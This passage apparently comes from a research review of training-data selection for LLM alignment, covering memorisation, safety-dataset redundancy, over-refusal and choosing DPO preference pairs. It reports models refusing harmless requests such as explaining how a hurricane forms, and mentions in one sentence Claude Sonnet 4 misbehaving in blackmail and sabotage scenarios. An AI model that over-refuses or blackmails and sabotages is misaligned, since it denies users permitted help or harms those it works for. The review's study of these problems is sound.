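A reward model passes on only a score for each answer, so very little of its training text can reach the model being trained. But text memorised in supervised fine-tuning often survived later reinforcement learning. Of 319 memorised examples, the model could still reproduce 43% to 47% afterwards, slightly less than the "majority" reported in the paper's abstract. The model produced invented file paths containing people's names in 55% of completions before reinforcement learning. Afterwards, it still did so in 55% with a strong KL penalty, but in only 13% with a weak one.

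Later work complicates the finding that models memorise little from reinforcement learning. Barbero and colleagues found that Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning on maths problems, sometimes reproduced its training questions word for word. It assigned many of the questions a higher probability than the base model did, in some cases a million times higher. Part of that increase could come from learning the general style of the questions.

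Reinforcement learning can also make a model memorise text that was never in the dataset. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) reports that models became much more likely to recall false facts they had made up during training, even ones they had retracted in the same answer. For comparable facts kept out of training, the effect was close to zero. Filtering the dataset beforehand can't directly prevent this, because the model writes the false facts itself.

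A model can still store information that it fails to recite. In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on harmless facts that contained no personal information. The share of email addresses they could extract from the model rose from 15.5% to 37%, so it must have already stored many addresses that it didn't readily produce before this training.

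### Does a memorised example affect anything else?

A high memorisation score shows that an example changed the model, but the change may only affect the model's output on that example. Zhang and colleagues used the same 400 models to measure how much training on one document improved accuracy on another. Documents with low memorisation scores had little influence on any single test document. Influence generally rose with memorisation but fell above a score of about 0.4, probably because many documents in that range were badly formatted and contained nothing useful to learn. The strongest influences were between almost identical texts.

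Eichin and colleagues set to zero the tiny fraction of Pythia's parameters that had contributed most to memorisation. The model could then reproduce almost none of the memorised sequences, but its loss on other text rose by less than 0.1.

A low score is just as ambiguous. Examples that each score close to zero, like the thousand refusals to poison a pet, may together have taught the model a general rule. Keeping only the high-scoring examples would lose that rule and retain many useless examples. For the one admission about deleted files, it would be more useful to measure whether training on it makes the model more likely to admit a different mistake, such as sending an invoice to the wrong customer.

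## Is most safety data redundant?

On standard safety tests, a model trained on a small random sample of a safety dataset often does almost as well as one trained on the whole dataset. One possible reason is that the model already learned during pretraining what harmful requests and refusals look like, so a few examples are enough to make it refuse.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment only teaches it which style or format to use with users. If this is right, a small set of good examples should be enough.

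"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 examples. Three quarters came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote 200 of the others. Human judges rated the model's answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of comparisons. The judges also tended to prefer its answers to those from the same base model trained on 52,000 examples. In experiments with a smaller model, more varied prompts and better answers both helped, but adding examples without adding variety did little.

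Only 13 of the 1,000 examples dealt with toxic or malicious requests. The model answered 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts safely, but only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It was more likely to answer unsafely when that intent was implicit. Thirteen examples were too few for reliable safety, even if alignment is mostly a matter of style.

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tested how shallow the change is. A language model's last layer converts the results of all the earlier layers into a score for each possible next token. They took the base version of Llama 2 and trained only this last layer, to imitate the probabilities given by Llama 2 Chat, the aligned version. A change there can favour some words over others, but it cannot affect how the earlier layers process the text. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter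 models:

| Model | Harmful answers | Truthful and informative answers | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 66% | 34% | 4% |
| Base model with new last layer | 0% | 66% | 14% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 0% | 68% | 23% |
| Base model trained on the LIMA examples | 84% | 42% | 6% |

Changing the last layer was enough for safety, but it brought only about half the improvement in mathematics. In one answer, the altered model set out the steps and did each multiplication correctly, but then added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894 instead of 694. The base and Chat models differed most in about the first ten tokens of an answer, and the new last layer removed nearly all of that difference. This may be why it did so well on safety, since the test prompts ask for harmful things outright, and a model that begins its answer with an apology will usually pass.

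The model trained on the LIMA examples gave more harmful answers than the base model, so even a shallow change can require the right examples. The experiment does not show how many examples the shallow change needs, because the last layer learned from Llama 2 Chat, which had already undergone extensive alignment training.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, gave the hypothesis a more exact form:

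complexity of a task at score δ, given a model = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ using that model

The program can contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the model's parameters, all in compressed form. The hypothesis is that, with access to a pretrained model, short programs are enough for many tasks that would otherwise need very long ones. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, so the researchers looked for short programs that work, which gives an upper limit on that length.

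A 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model solved 72.2% of the problems in a school mathematics test when given a program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes. Without such a program, the pretrained models in the study solved between 2.6% and 29.6%. Measured by program length, even mathematics can be fairly superficial. Vergara-Browne and colleagues criticise the last-layer test because it produces neither short programs nor high accuracy, and they see no reason to limit "superficial" to what one layer can learn. However, the final gains in performance can require a much longer program. SmolLM3, a smaller model, needed about 6 gigabytes to reach its best mathematics score.

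They did not measure a safety task, and their measure counts only the finished program, not the data used to find it. A developer might train on 100,000 examples to find a small set of parameter changes, and the program would contain only those changes. A short program therefore doesn't prove that most of the training data was redundant. Training on less of it would test that directly.

### Training on fewer safety examples

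In an early experiment of this kind, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, 2023) added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general instructions and trained three models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. The safety prompts came from people's attempts to get harmful answers from a model, and GPT-3.5 wrote new answers, mostly refusals. A few hundred examples, about 3% of the mix, made the models much safer with little effect on standard benchmarks. With too many, the models began to refuse harmless questions, such as how to kill weeds. The experiment used at most 2,000 safety examples, so it couldn't show whether most examples in a set of tens of thousands would be redundant.

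Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, compared training on a full public safety dataset with training on 2,400 random examples from it, using the same settings. They did this with Qwen3.5-9B-Base and a version of Llama 3.1 8B that they had first trained on 52,000 general instructions. The datasets were TRIDENT-Edge and TRIDENT-Core, which contain machine-written harmful requests, and WildJailbreak, which contains jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and harmless requests that look harmful.

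In the table below, the safety score is 100 minus the average unsafe rate on six sets of harmful prompts. The other score is the average percentage of harmless but harmful-looking requests that the model answered. LIS (Less is Safer) is the researchers' own dataset.

| Training data | Llama: safety | Llama: harmless answered | Qwen: safety | Qwen: harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIDENT-Edge, random 2,400 | 97.7 | 48.0 | 94.9 | 64.6 |
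| TRIDENT-Edge, all 19,000 | 98.0 | 50.8 | 97.2 | 59.7 |
| TRIDENT-Core, random 2,400 | 96.9 | 52.2 | 95.8 | 64.7 |
| TRIDENT-Core, all 26,000 | 97.5 | 49.3 | 96.1 | 62.6 |
| WildJailbreak, random 2,400 | 82.3 | 63.2 | 89.8 | 66.8 |
| WildJailbreak, all 262,000 | 89.3 | 71.5 | 89.9 | 71.5 |
| LIS, 2,400 | 95.6 | 72.3 | 90.3 | 84.1 |

Llama fine-tuned on 2,400 random examples from TRIDENT-Edge, an eighth of the dataset, did almost as well as Llama fine-tuned on all of it. Because the examples were random, almost any other 2,400 would presumably have worked too. This is better evidence of redundancy than a carefully selected subset could give.

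The scores are so close to 100 that important differences between them can look small. Qwen's unsafe rate was 5.1% with the random subset of TRIDENT-Edge and 2.8% with the full dataset, so the other 16,600 examples prevented almost half of the remaining unsafe answers. Most of that improvement was on jailbreaks, and on one set of them the unsafe rate fell from 6.8% to 2.3%.

The rest of WildJailbreak improved Llama's safety score by 7 points and Qwen's by only 0.1, so the same examples can be useful for one model and redundant for another. WildJailbreak's random part did worse on safety than TRIDENT's random part, possibly because some of its 2,400 examples were harmless requests, which taught the model nothing about refusing.

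Models also trained for longer on the larger datasets. Every run made two passes through its data in batches of 32, so 2,400 examples took 150 gradient steps, TRIDENT-Edge took about 1,200 and WildJailbreak took about 16,400. Some of the benefit of the full datasets may come from the extra steps, and a model trained for longer on the random subset might have done as well.

### Do well-chosen examples help?

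Li and colleagues also trained Llama on increasing amounts of TRIDENT-Edge. The unsafe rate was 2.75% with 600 examples, 1.0% with 1,000 and 0.7% with 1,800. They concluded that the improvement levels off at around 1,000 examples. The test had 2,000 prompts, so the difference between 1,000 and 1,800 examples is six unsafe answers. But the test prompts also came from TRIDENT-Edge, and it might take more examples for the improvement to level off on unfamiliar kinds of request.

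To choose the safety examples for LIS, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activations down into many features, of which only a few are active at a time. Many features correspond to recognisable topics, such as copyright or biological weapons. They gave each feature a score based on how often it was active in safety prompts and in general ones:

feature score = log [p_safe / (1 − p_safe)] − log [p_general / (1 − p_general)]

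p_safe and p_general are the shares of safety and general prompts in which the feature is active. A feature active in 2% of safety prompts and 0.1% of general ones scores 3.0, while one active in 60% and 50% scores 0.4. The formula therefore gives rare features a high score if they are much more common in safety prompts. Features with a score above zero counted as safety-related.

The software then added prompts to the dataset one at a time, each time choosing the one with the most new safety features per word. A 17-word question about getting away with corporate fraud ranked eighth because it touched on fraud, legal loopholes and accountability. A 212-word request that kept returning to the justification of violent protests ranked 18,773rd. When Li and colleagues did not divide by length, the method tended to select long prompts. The resulting model handled several kinds of jailbreak well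 but was worse at refusing simple harmful requests.

In one comparison, Li and colleagues chose 1,200 examples from TRIDENT-Core. The unsafe rate, averaged over the six test sets, was 8.9% with their method and 13.1% with random selection. They take this as evidence that covering more features makes a dataset better. However, deliberately choosing examples that covered few features gave 13.2%, about the same as random selection, which is hard to explain if coverage is what matters.

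That comparison also used a tenth of the main experiment's learning rate, partly because this made differences between datasets easier to see. At the normal rate, Llama scored 97.9 for safety after training on 2,400 prompts chosen for coverage and 97.7 after training on 2,400 random ones from TRIDENT-Edge. Careful selection seems to help when training is light, but it made almost no difference at the normal rate.

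The finished LIS dataset has 1,200 safety examples and 1,200 harmless requests that look harmful, with answers that help where they safely can. Models trained on it were less safe than those trained on random TRIDENT examples, but they answered many more harmless requests. Most of that gain must come from the harmless half, because Llama answered only 43.5% of the harmless requests when all its training data came from the method used for the safety half.

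### Seven hundred examples or sixty thousand?

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, needed even fewer examples to make reasoning models safer. These models write out their thinking before they answer. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activations whether it would refuse. In poorly aligned models, the predicted chance of refusal was high during the thinking but fell sharply over the last few tokens before the answer, a drop they call the refusal cliff. Switching off a few of the components that caused the drop reduced harmful answers to below 10%, which suggests the models could already recognise harmful requests.

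They then selected the 700 examples with the largest drops from about 40,000 WildJailbreak examples, or 1.75% of the pool (the paper gives both 1.3% and 1.7%). They tested two models on two sets of attacks. Before training, 19% to 38% of the attacks succeeded. Training on the whole pool reduced this to 1% to 2.5%, and training on the 700 examples reduced it to 3% to 6%. The 700 examples produced most of the improvement, but two to six times as many attacks succeeded as after training on the whole pool. The main results don't include a comparison with 700 randomly chosen examples, which might have done just as well.

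At the other extreme, Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Equilibrate RLHF* that a model needs at least 60,000 safety examples for the best results when nobody controls the mix. They further trained instruction-tuned models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on about 260,000 general examples plus different amounts of safety data. They divided harmful requests by where the risk lies. In some, the user means harm but mentions nothing obviously dangerous. In others, the user means no harm but the subject is dangerous, as when someone asks about heroin by the chemical name "acetomorphine", which resembles the name of a common painkiller.

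Safety stopped improving after about 3,000 examples for requests of the first kind, but was still improving at much larger numbers for the second. The superficial alignment hypothesis would explain this difference. A model can learn from a few examples to refuse people who mean harm, but it can't recognise a drug's name if pretraining never taught it what the name refers to. Giving the model access to an outside information source and asking it to check its answers raised the safety score on requests of the second kind from 73% to 90%, so fine-tuning isn't the only way to supply the missing facts.

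Tan and colleagues concluded that about 13,000 examples are enough with a better mix: 10,000 about dangerous subjects and 3,000 about harmful intent. They added 1,000 that combined both for their main comparison, which included these results for Qwen2-7B:

| Safety training | Safe answers, hard questions from a search app | Safe answers, BeaverTails | General abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 54.5% | 93.0% | 79.5 |
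| DPO, 20,000 examples | 69.9% | 95.3% | 79.3 |
| DPO, 60,000 examples | 76.6% | 98.2% | 71.0 |
| New mix and method, 14,000 examples | 90.8% | 97.1% | 80.4 |

Training on the 60,000 examples still gave the best result on BeaverTails, a public safety test, but it lowered the average score on general abilities by more than 8 points. Training on the 14,000 examples gave far better results on the hard questions. It's unclear how much of that came from the mix, because Tan and colleagues also changed the training method to ignore less important parts of the answers.

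The number of examples needed also depends on the model. In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) used DPO on four models that their developers had already aligned. For each model, they kept only the requests it had answered unsafely, and paired each unsafe answer with a safe one from another model. They then tested the models on topics and jailbreak types that were not in the training data.

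Three of the four models made most of their gains with the first 2,000 pairs, while Qwen 2.5 7B kept improving steadily with more. With only 1,000 pairs, Llama 3.1 8B became safer than a Qwen model nine times its size. The number of pairs mattered more than how many topics or jailbreak types they covered. But the researchers had already removed the examples that each model got right, so the dataset contained only the models' own failures.

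### How refusals spread to harmless requests

Safety examples can also make a model refuse harmless requests. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* reports an experiment modelled on Bianchi and colleagues' work, with 20,000 general instructions and 1,000 refusals. As training went on, three models refused more of the harmful prompts, but also more of the harmless prompts that resembled them. By the end, all three refused more than 20% of these harmless prompts. The smallest model was temporarily more likely to refuse even ordinary requests. In the early and middle stages of training, it had about a 10% chance of refusing to describe how a hurricane forms.

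The cause is the similarity factor in Ren and Sutherland's formula for how training on one prompt changes the answer to another. The researchers measured this factor for 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmless lookalikes and 25 ordinary prompts. It was especially high between the harmful prompts and the lookalikes, and it stayed high throughout training. Training on a question about firing people the user dislikes changes many of the same parameters as training on one about cutting jobs at a company, so learning to refuse the first also makes the model more likely to refuse the second.

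To weaken this link, the researchers added a training stage before the refusal training, which they left unchanged. They used 500 harmful prompts and 250 harmless lookalikes to train one of the model's middle layers to represent the two groups differently. On one large test, the share of harmless requests that Qwen2.5-7B answered rose from 34% to 71%, while its safety score fell only from 95% to 94%. Without the extra stage, adding the lookalikes with helpful answers to the fine-tuning data raised the share to 53%. The extra stage lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy on some knowledge tests by about 5 points.

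Surplus examples do not always make over-refusal worse. In Li and colleagues' experiments, most of the increase in over-refusal had already occurred with 2,400 examples, when Llama answered only 48% of the harmless requests. After training on all 19,000 examples from TRIDENT-Edge, Llama answered slightly more (50.8%), although Qwen answered fewer. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues found a much larger effect with DPO. After 50,000 examples, Llama 3.1 8B refused up to 35% of the harmless prompts in one test and 70% in a harder version, while Qwen 2.5 72B hardly changed even with 100,000.

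The difference may come partly from the training method. A well-learned refusal barely changes the model in supervised fine-tuning, but the weight on a DPO pair falls slowly as the model learns it, so surplus pairs may keep making the model more likely to refuse. No experiment here isolates this effect, and the difference between Llama and Qwen shows that the model matters too.

The wording of refusals matters too. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned models on 1,024 general instructions and 256 safety prompts. One version of the safety answers opened with a stock sentence such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that" and then gave the reason. Another gave only the reason. Trained with the stock sentence, Llama 3.1 8B answered 39% of the harmless prompts in a standard test and refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. Trained without it, the model answered 71%. Removing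 the sentence left the model's rate of helping with harmful requests at 2% on one test and raised it from 2% to 6% on another.

Kim and Kim suggest that a stock sentence teaches the model to link refusal with superficial features of a request, such as the words "blow up". When the reasons for refusing instead named the specific harmful act, such as counterfeiting money, the share of harmless prompts answered rose to 80%. So 256 examples can be enough to cause severe over-refusal, and rewriting them may help more than removing some.

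### What the safety tests leave out

These studies test with fixed sets of prompts, but a real attacker can reword a request until it works. At the unsafe rates for Qwen and TRIDENT-Edge, an attacker making 50 independent attempts would succeed at least once 76% of the time against the model trained on the whole dataset, and 93% of the time against the one trained on 2,400 examples. Real attempts aren't independent, since the attacker can learn from each failure. Fixed prompts can't show whether more safety data would make this kind of attack harder.

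Removing examples at random is also riskier for rare harms, which barely affect an average score. If TRIDENT-Edge contains one example about forging a ship's safety certificate, a random sample of 2,400 has a one in eight chance of including it. Selecting examples by their features might help with rare harms even if it does little for common requests. The 1,200 safety examples in LIS covered 91.7% of the features that a language model labelled as safety-related, compared with 70.8% for a random set of the same size. Li and colleagues still warn that such a small dataset may miss extreme cases.

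Nearly all the safety tests assess a model's written answer to a single prompt, without giving it tools or a long task in which it might delete files or hide a mistake. Good results may be weak evidence of how it would behave in such tasks. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, had already been through Anthropic's safety training when it misbehaved in Kutasov and colleagues' scenarios about blackmail and sabotage.

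Finally, the starting model may already have had safety training. Tan et al. and Garcia-Gasulla et al. both started from models that had been through instruction tuning or alignment, so their new examples only had to add to that training. General training data can also contain refusals, and Bianchi et al. note that models trained on conversations with ChatGPT pick up some of its caution. Li et al. began with models that had no dedicated safety training, but their main comparison doesn't include scores from before training on the safety examples, so it's unclear how much those examples helped. A model trained on no refusals at all might need many more than 2,400 safety examples.

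## Which preference pairs should be kept, the easy or the hard?

Random subsets of safety data work surprisingly well, but a developer might do better by choosing examples deliberately. For preference pairs, researchers have mostly argued about whether to keep those that a model can tell apart most easily or the hardest ones. Most of the evidence favours dropping the hardest pairs before DPO, but few of the studies test safety, and they measure difficulty in different ways, so the same pair can be easy in one study and hard in another.

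### Dropping the hardest half

Gao and colleagues argued for keeping easy pairs. Their four models learned held-out pairs in a consistent order, which suggests that difficulty is a fairly stable property of a pair. But finding a pair's learned step, the point after which the model reliably favours the chosen answer, requires checking the pair after every gradient step, which is too slow for a whole dataset.

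They therefore used the validation loss, a pair's DPO loss under a model trained only on other pairs from the same dataset. Within each of the four models, the average learned step and the average validation loss correlated at 0.92 to 0.93.

The validation loss has a natural midpoint. If training on the other pairs leaves the margin at zero, the loss is 0.69. It is lower if the other pairs taught the model to favour the chosen answer, and higher if they taught it to favour the rejected one. An easy pair is therefore one whose lesson the rest of the dataset already teaches. This makes the easy pairs look like the redundant ones, and yet they are the ones that Gao and colleagues keep. Their method, Selective DPO, works like this:

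1. Split the dataset at random into two halves, and train a separate copy of the model on each half with DPO.
2. Use each copy to compute the loss on the half it did not train on.
3. Do this for three random splits, which gives six trained copies and three losses for every pair, and average the three.
4. Sort the pairs by average loss, keep the lowest part (half, in the main experiment), and train the original model on it with DPO, from easiest to hardest.

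Selective DPO uses more compute than ordinary DPO because it trains six copies on half the data each, which takes as many gradient steps as three full runs. Its purpose is to improve the model.

The main test used UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 pairs in which language models rated the answers. These are the win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, with and without a correction for the judge's preference for long answers:

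| Training | Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B, corrected | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 6.2% | 8.4% | 4.6% | 6.2% |
| DPO on all pairs | 12.5% | 15.1% | 15.5% | 18.2% |
| DPO with suspect labels flipped | 13.1% | 15.4% | 15.9% | 19.1% |
| Selective DPO on the easiest half | 28.9% | 27.1% | 25.3% | 24.9% |

Dropping the hardest half raised the uncorrected win rate by 16 points for Mistral and almost 10 for Llama. Gao and colleagues took the figures for ordinary DPO from an earlier paper, so different training settings may explain part of the gap. In a more controlled experiment, they trained four models three ways with the same settings: on all pairs in random order, on all pairs from easy to hard, and on only the easy pairs in random order. The models did better when trained on easy pairs, and the order of those pairs made little difference. Including the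 hard pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4% overall.

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reran the comparison in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, and found weaker support for Selective DPO. For Llama 3 8B, Selective DPO won 30.4% of comparisons and ordinary DPO won 16.8%, but after correcting for length the figures were 8.9% and 9.4%. Ordinary DPO also did better for Mistral after the correction. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that Selective DPO tends to produce longer answers, so some of the original gain may be due to length.

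### Are the hardest pairs mislabelled?

A pair will have a high validation loss if someone has marked the wrong answer as chosen, because the correctly labelled pairs teach the opposite. To test whether this explained the harm, Gao and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected answers in the hardest 40% of a smaller dataset, Argilla-7k. Training on the swapped pairs still lowered performance, so they concluded that label errors were not the main cause.

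However, the test can't rule out label errors as a cause. Suppose a quarter of the hardest 40% of pairs have wrong labels. Swapping all the labels in that 40% corrects that quarter but makes the other three quarters wrong, so the result would be bad even if label errors had caused all the original harm. Swapping only the labels that a reward model disagreed with is a fairer test, though it relies on the reward model being right. That raised win rates by less than a point, as the table shows.

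The examples in the paper's appendix suggest that many of the pairs ranked hardest contain errors. In one of the three hardest pairs, the task is to add punctuation to a line about a ferry trip. The rejected answer does this, while the chosen one adds a long description of the coast. In another, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The rejected answer is "Yes", and the chosen one is a gushing response about the World Cup in the voice of an excited child. In the three easiest pairs, the rejected answer is the one written in a giggly, gushing style, so these two labels contradict the preference in the easy pairs. Gao and colleagues describe the most difficult examples as likely to be mislabelled, among other problems.

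Pairs near the 60th percentile of difficulty are correctly labelled, but they need skills the model may lack, such as adding very large numbers or translating from Japanese into Filipino. Dropping them can hurt performance. On the school mathematics test GSM8K, Mistral scored 40.7% before preference training, 30.4% after ordinary DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the Selective DPO score to 28.6%. Part of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, but Selective DPO also scored below ordinary DPO on this test for the other three models.

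### Larger models can use harder pairs

If hard pairs are harmful because they exceed a model's abilities, a larger model should be able to use more of them. Gao and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen 2.5 on Argilla-7k, sorted from easy to hard, and fitted a curve to the win rate over ten runs per size. The win rate peaked after 64% of the data for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for the 7-billion model and 81% for the 14-billion model.

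The perceptron theory of Sorscher and colleagues would predict the opposite trend. In that theory, hard examples help when there are many examples per parameter, and a larger model has fewer examples per parameter, so it should need easier ones. Pretraining probably explains the difference, since a larger pretrained model starts out with more of the skills that the hard pairs require.

If the trend continues, the largest current models should be able to use nearly all correctly labelled pairs, but three sizes of one model family on 7,000 pairs are weak evidence for that. To get the full benefit, a developer would also have to measure difficulty separately for each model. When a 3-billion-parameter model ranked the pairs for a 7-billion-parameter one, the larger model still benefited, but slightly less than from its own ranking.

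### The case for the hardest tenth

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend the opposite. They take a model already trained on preferences and compute its implicit reward margin, which they call the reward gap, on every pair. They keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps and use them to train a different model.

One argument for keeping pairs with a small gap is that they have a large weight in the DPO loss and so push the model strongly. But that weight applies to the model used to compute the gap. Every pair starts with a margin of zero and the same weight in the model about to be trained, so the argument doesn't show that the selected pairs will push that model harder.

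The ranking also uses the signed gap rather than its size, so pairs on which the aligned model favours the rejected answer come first because their gaps are negative. If at least a tenth of the dataset has negative gaps, the aligned model will get every selected pair "wrong", and many of those pairs could be labelling mistakes. The theoretical argument assumes that no gap is negative.

The method nevertheless did slightly better than random selection. Qi and colleagues used DPO to train a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on pairs from four datasets. These are its length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4o as the judge:

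| Dataset | All pairs | Random 10% | 10% with the smallest gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP (385,000 pairs) | 17.8% | 16.6% | 17.9% |
| Skywork (77,000) | 18.1% | 19.6% | 20.6% |
| UltraFeedback (61,000) | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow (100,000) | 18.7% | 18.6% | 19.9% |

The advantage over a random tenth is between 0.9 and 1.3 points. Pang and colleagues give a standard error of about 1.3 points for a win rate of this size on the same benchmark, so no single row is convincing, although all four show an advantage. Training on a random tenth came within about a point of training on the full dataset or beat it, which again suggests that most pairs in these datasets are redundant for this kind of test.

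The comparison is also a poor test of Selective DPO. Qi and colleagues found a baseline by that name no better than random selection, but they describe it as choosing pairs with a large policy margin and low reward-model uncertainty. Gao and colleagues' Selective DPO ranks pairs by held-out loss and keeps about half the data, not a tenth.

Another experiment suggests that the pairs with the very smallest gaps are bad even by this measure. Qi and colleagues trained reward models on different shares of SHP. Training on the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps gave 70.6% accuracy on the test set RewardBench, about the same as the full dataset (70.1%), but training on the smallest 5% gave only 62.8%. Wrong labels are a more likely reason for the drop than a shortage of data, since they should be most concentrated among the pairs with the smallest gaps. Moreover, 5% of SHP is about 19,000 pairs,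 and training on a tenth of UltraFeedback, about 6,000 pairs, gave 73.3%.

### Training on hard pairs in a different way

Pang and colleagues agree that DPO on hard pairs does harm, but argue against throwing those pairs away. They measure difficulty by the gap between the dataset's ratings for the two responses, so a pair rated 8 and 7.5 is hard and one rated 9 and 3 is easy. When they trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each of three difficulty levels, the win rate fell as the gap shrank.

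They attribute this to likelihood displacement, in which DPO makes the chosen answer less probable along with the rejected one. This tends to happen when the two answers are nearly the same. Their method, MixDPO, avoids the problem by training on the easy pairs with DPO, then running SFT on only the chosen answers from the hard pairs. With Llama 3 8B, it reached a length-corrected win rate of 14.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 9.4% for ordinary DPO. On the difficult prompts of Arena-Hard, it did worse, with 16.6% against 20.4%.

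The method is sensitive to how many pairs count as hard. The best result came from using SFT on only the 7,387 pairs with the smallest gaps, about an eighth of UltraFeedback. When about half of the pairs went to SFT, the corrected win rate fell to 3.8%, no better than before preference training. Using all the chosen answers for SFT, with no DPO, gave 0.3%. The answers in UltraFeedback are evidently not good enough to imitate in bulk, so the benefit from the hard pairs is limited to a small group of them.

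### Influence and the middle of the range

A developer could skip difficulty and estimate directly which pairs help. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, scored each pair by this estimate of its influence on a separate validation set:

influence of a pair = (average gradient on the validation pairs) · (gradient on this pair)

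The dot stands for the dot product of two vectors, which is large and positive when they point the same way. A gradient step on a high-scoring pair should also lower the loss on the validation pairs. The full influence formula also corrects for the curvature of the loss, but the correction takes too much computation for a language model.

One study divided 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback into three equal groups by influence and continued training two small models on each group. Training on the low-influence pairs made the models worse on 300 test pairs, until they favoured the rejected answers on average. The high-influence pairs helped at first, but then the test loss rose even though the average margin kept growing. Margins grew a lot on some pairs but shrank on many others. Only the middle group improved both loss and margin throughout.

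Computing influence for 5,000 pairs took about ten hours with a one-billion-parameter model. Zhang and colleagues replaced it with two quicker measures that correlate with influence. One is the implicit reward margin after brief training. The other is the difference in loss between the current model and a copy trained on the validation pairs, which closely resembles the reducible loss of Mindermann and colleagues. They kept the pairs in the middle of the range on both measures, discarding both the easiest and the hardest.

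The figures below are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval. They are much higher than those above because each model is compared with its own starting point. Each selection contains 64% of the pairs.

| Training pairs | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 78.4% | 63.9% |
| Random | 75.9% | 64.1% |
| Chosen by an external reward model | 83.8% | 69.4% |
| Middle of both measures | 87.1% | 71.5% |

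Zhang and colleagues conclude that the value of a pair depends on the model, because their method selected different pairs for different models. That seems right, but for these two models, selecting pairs with the external reward model, whose scores don't depend on the model in training, achieved more than 60% of the improvement over the full dataset. Llama trained only on the pairs that the method dropped still beat its starting point in 61% of comparisons, although adding them to the selected pairs lowered the win rate from 87% to 78%.

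### When the labels are right

All these studies use real labels, so they can't fully separate difficulty from error. *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?* (Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues, ICLR 2026) tries to separate them by assuming an oracle, a reward model whose scores count as the truth. A pair is easy if the oracle gives the two answers very different scores. The paper tests training on easy and hard pairs for reward models, DPO and GRPO.

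Easier pairs consistently gave better results, especially with smaller models, and the advantage remained with noise added to the reward estimates. Training on the easiest 20% often matched or beat training on the full dataset. This is good evidence that wrong labels aren't the only problem with hard pairs. If the oracle rates two answers 7.1 and 7.0, the label may be correct, but it contains little information about what makes an answer better.

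Two earlier papers also favour pairs with large gaps. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, found that filtering for pairs with large differences in reward improved reward models, and that the same was true for DPO. *Less is More* (2025) selects pairs with large margins by combining scores from external reward models with the implicit margin, because the two are noisy in different ways.

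### Choosing pairs that preserve general abilities

Preference training can make a model worse at tasks such as mathematics and programming, a loss known as the alignment tax. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, tried to choose pairs that keep this loss small. Their method, BALIGN, gives each pair a risk score based on three features.

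The first feature is how much the starting model already favours one of the answers:

reference margin = average log-probability per token of the chosen answer − the same average for the rejected answer

A large positive margin means the model already prefers the chosen answer, so training on the pair changes the parameters without teaching the model much. A large negative margin means training has to reverse a strong preference for the rejected answer. BALIGN penalises both, but for Llama it weights positive margins three times as heavily as negative ones. The second feature is the difference in length between the two answers, and the third is how closely the pair's vocabulary resembles that of general tasks.

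Kim and colleagues tested the features one at a time by dividing a dataset into fifths. Training on the fifth with the least risky reference margins lowered the general ability of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by 0.1 points, and training on the riskiest fifth lowered it by 3.5. This fits how DPO works, since pairs that the model already ranks correctly still update it. Resemblance to general tasks had no clear effect on general ability, although the paper's theory predicted one. However, the model learned less about the preferences from pairs with a high resemblance.

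They then trained on 5% of HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences with separate parts for helpfulness and harmlessness. These are the results for harmlessness with the same Llama model. General ability is the average score on five tests, and preference accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the model gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one.

| Training pairs | General ability | Preference accuracy |
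|---|---|---|
| None | 76.9 | 45.3% |
| All | 71.4 | 53.9% |
| Random 5% | 75.8 | 52.3% |
| 5% chosen by BALIGN | 75.9 | 56.1% |

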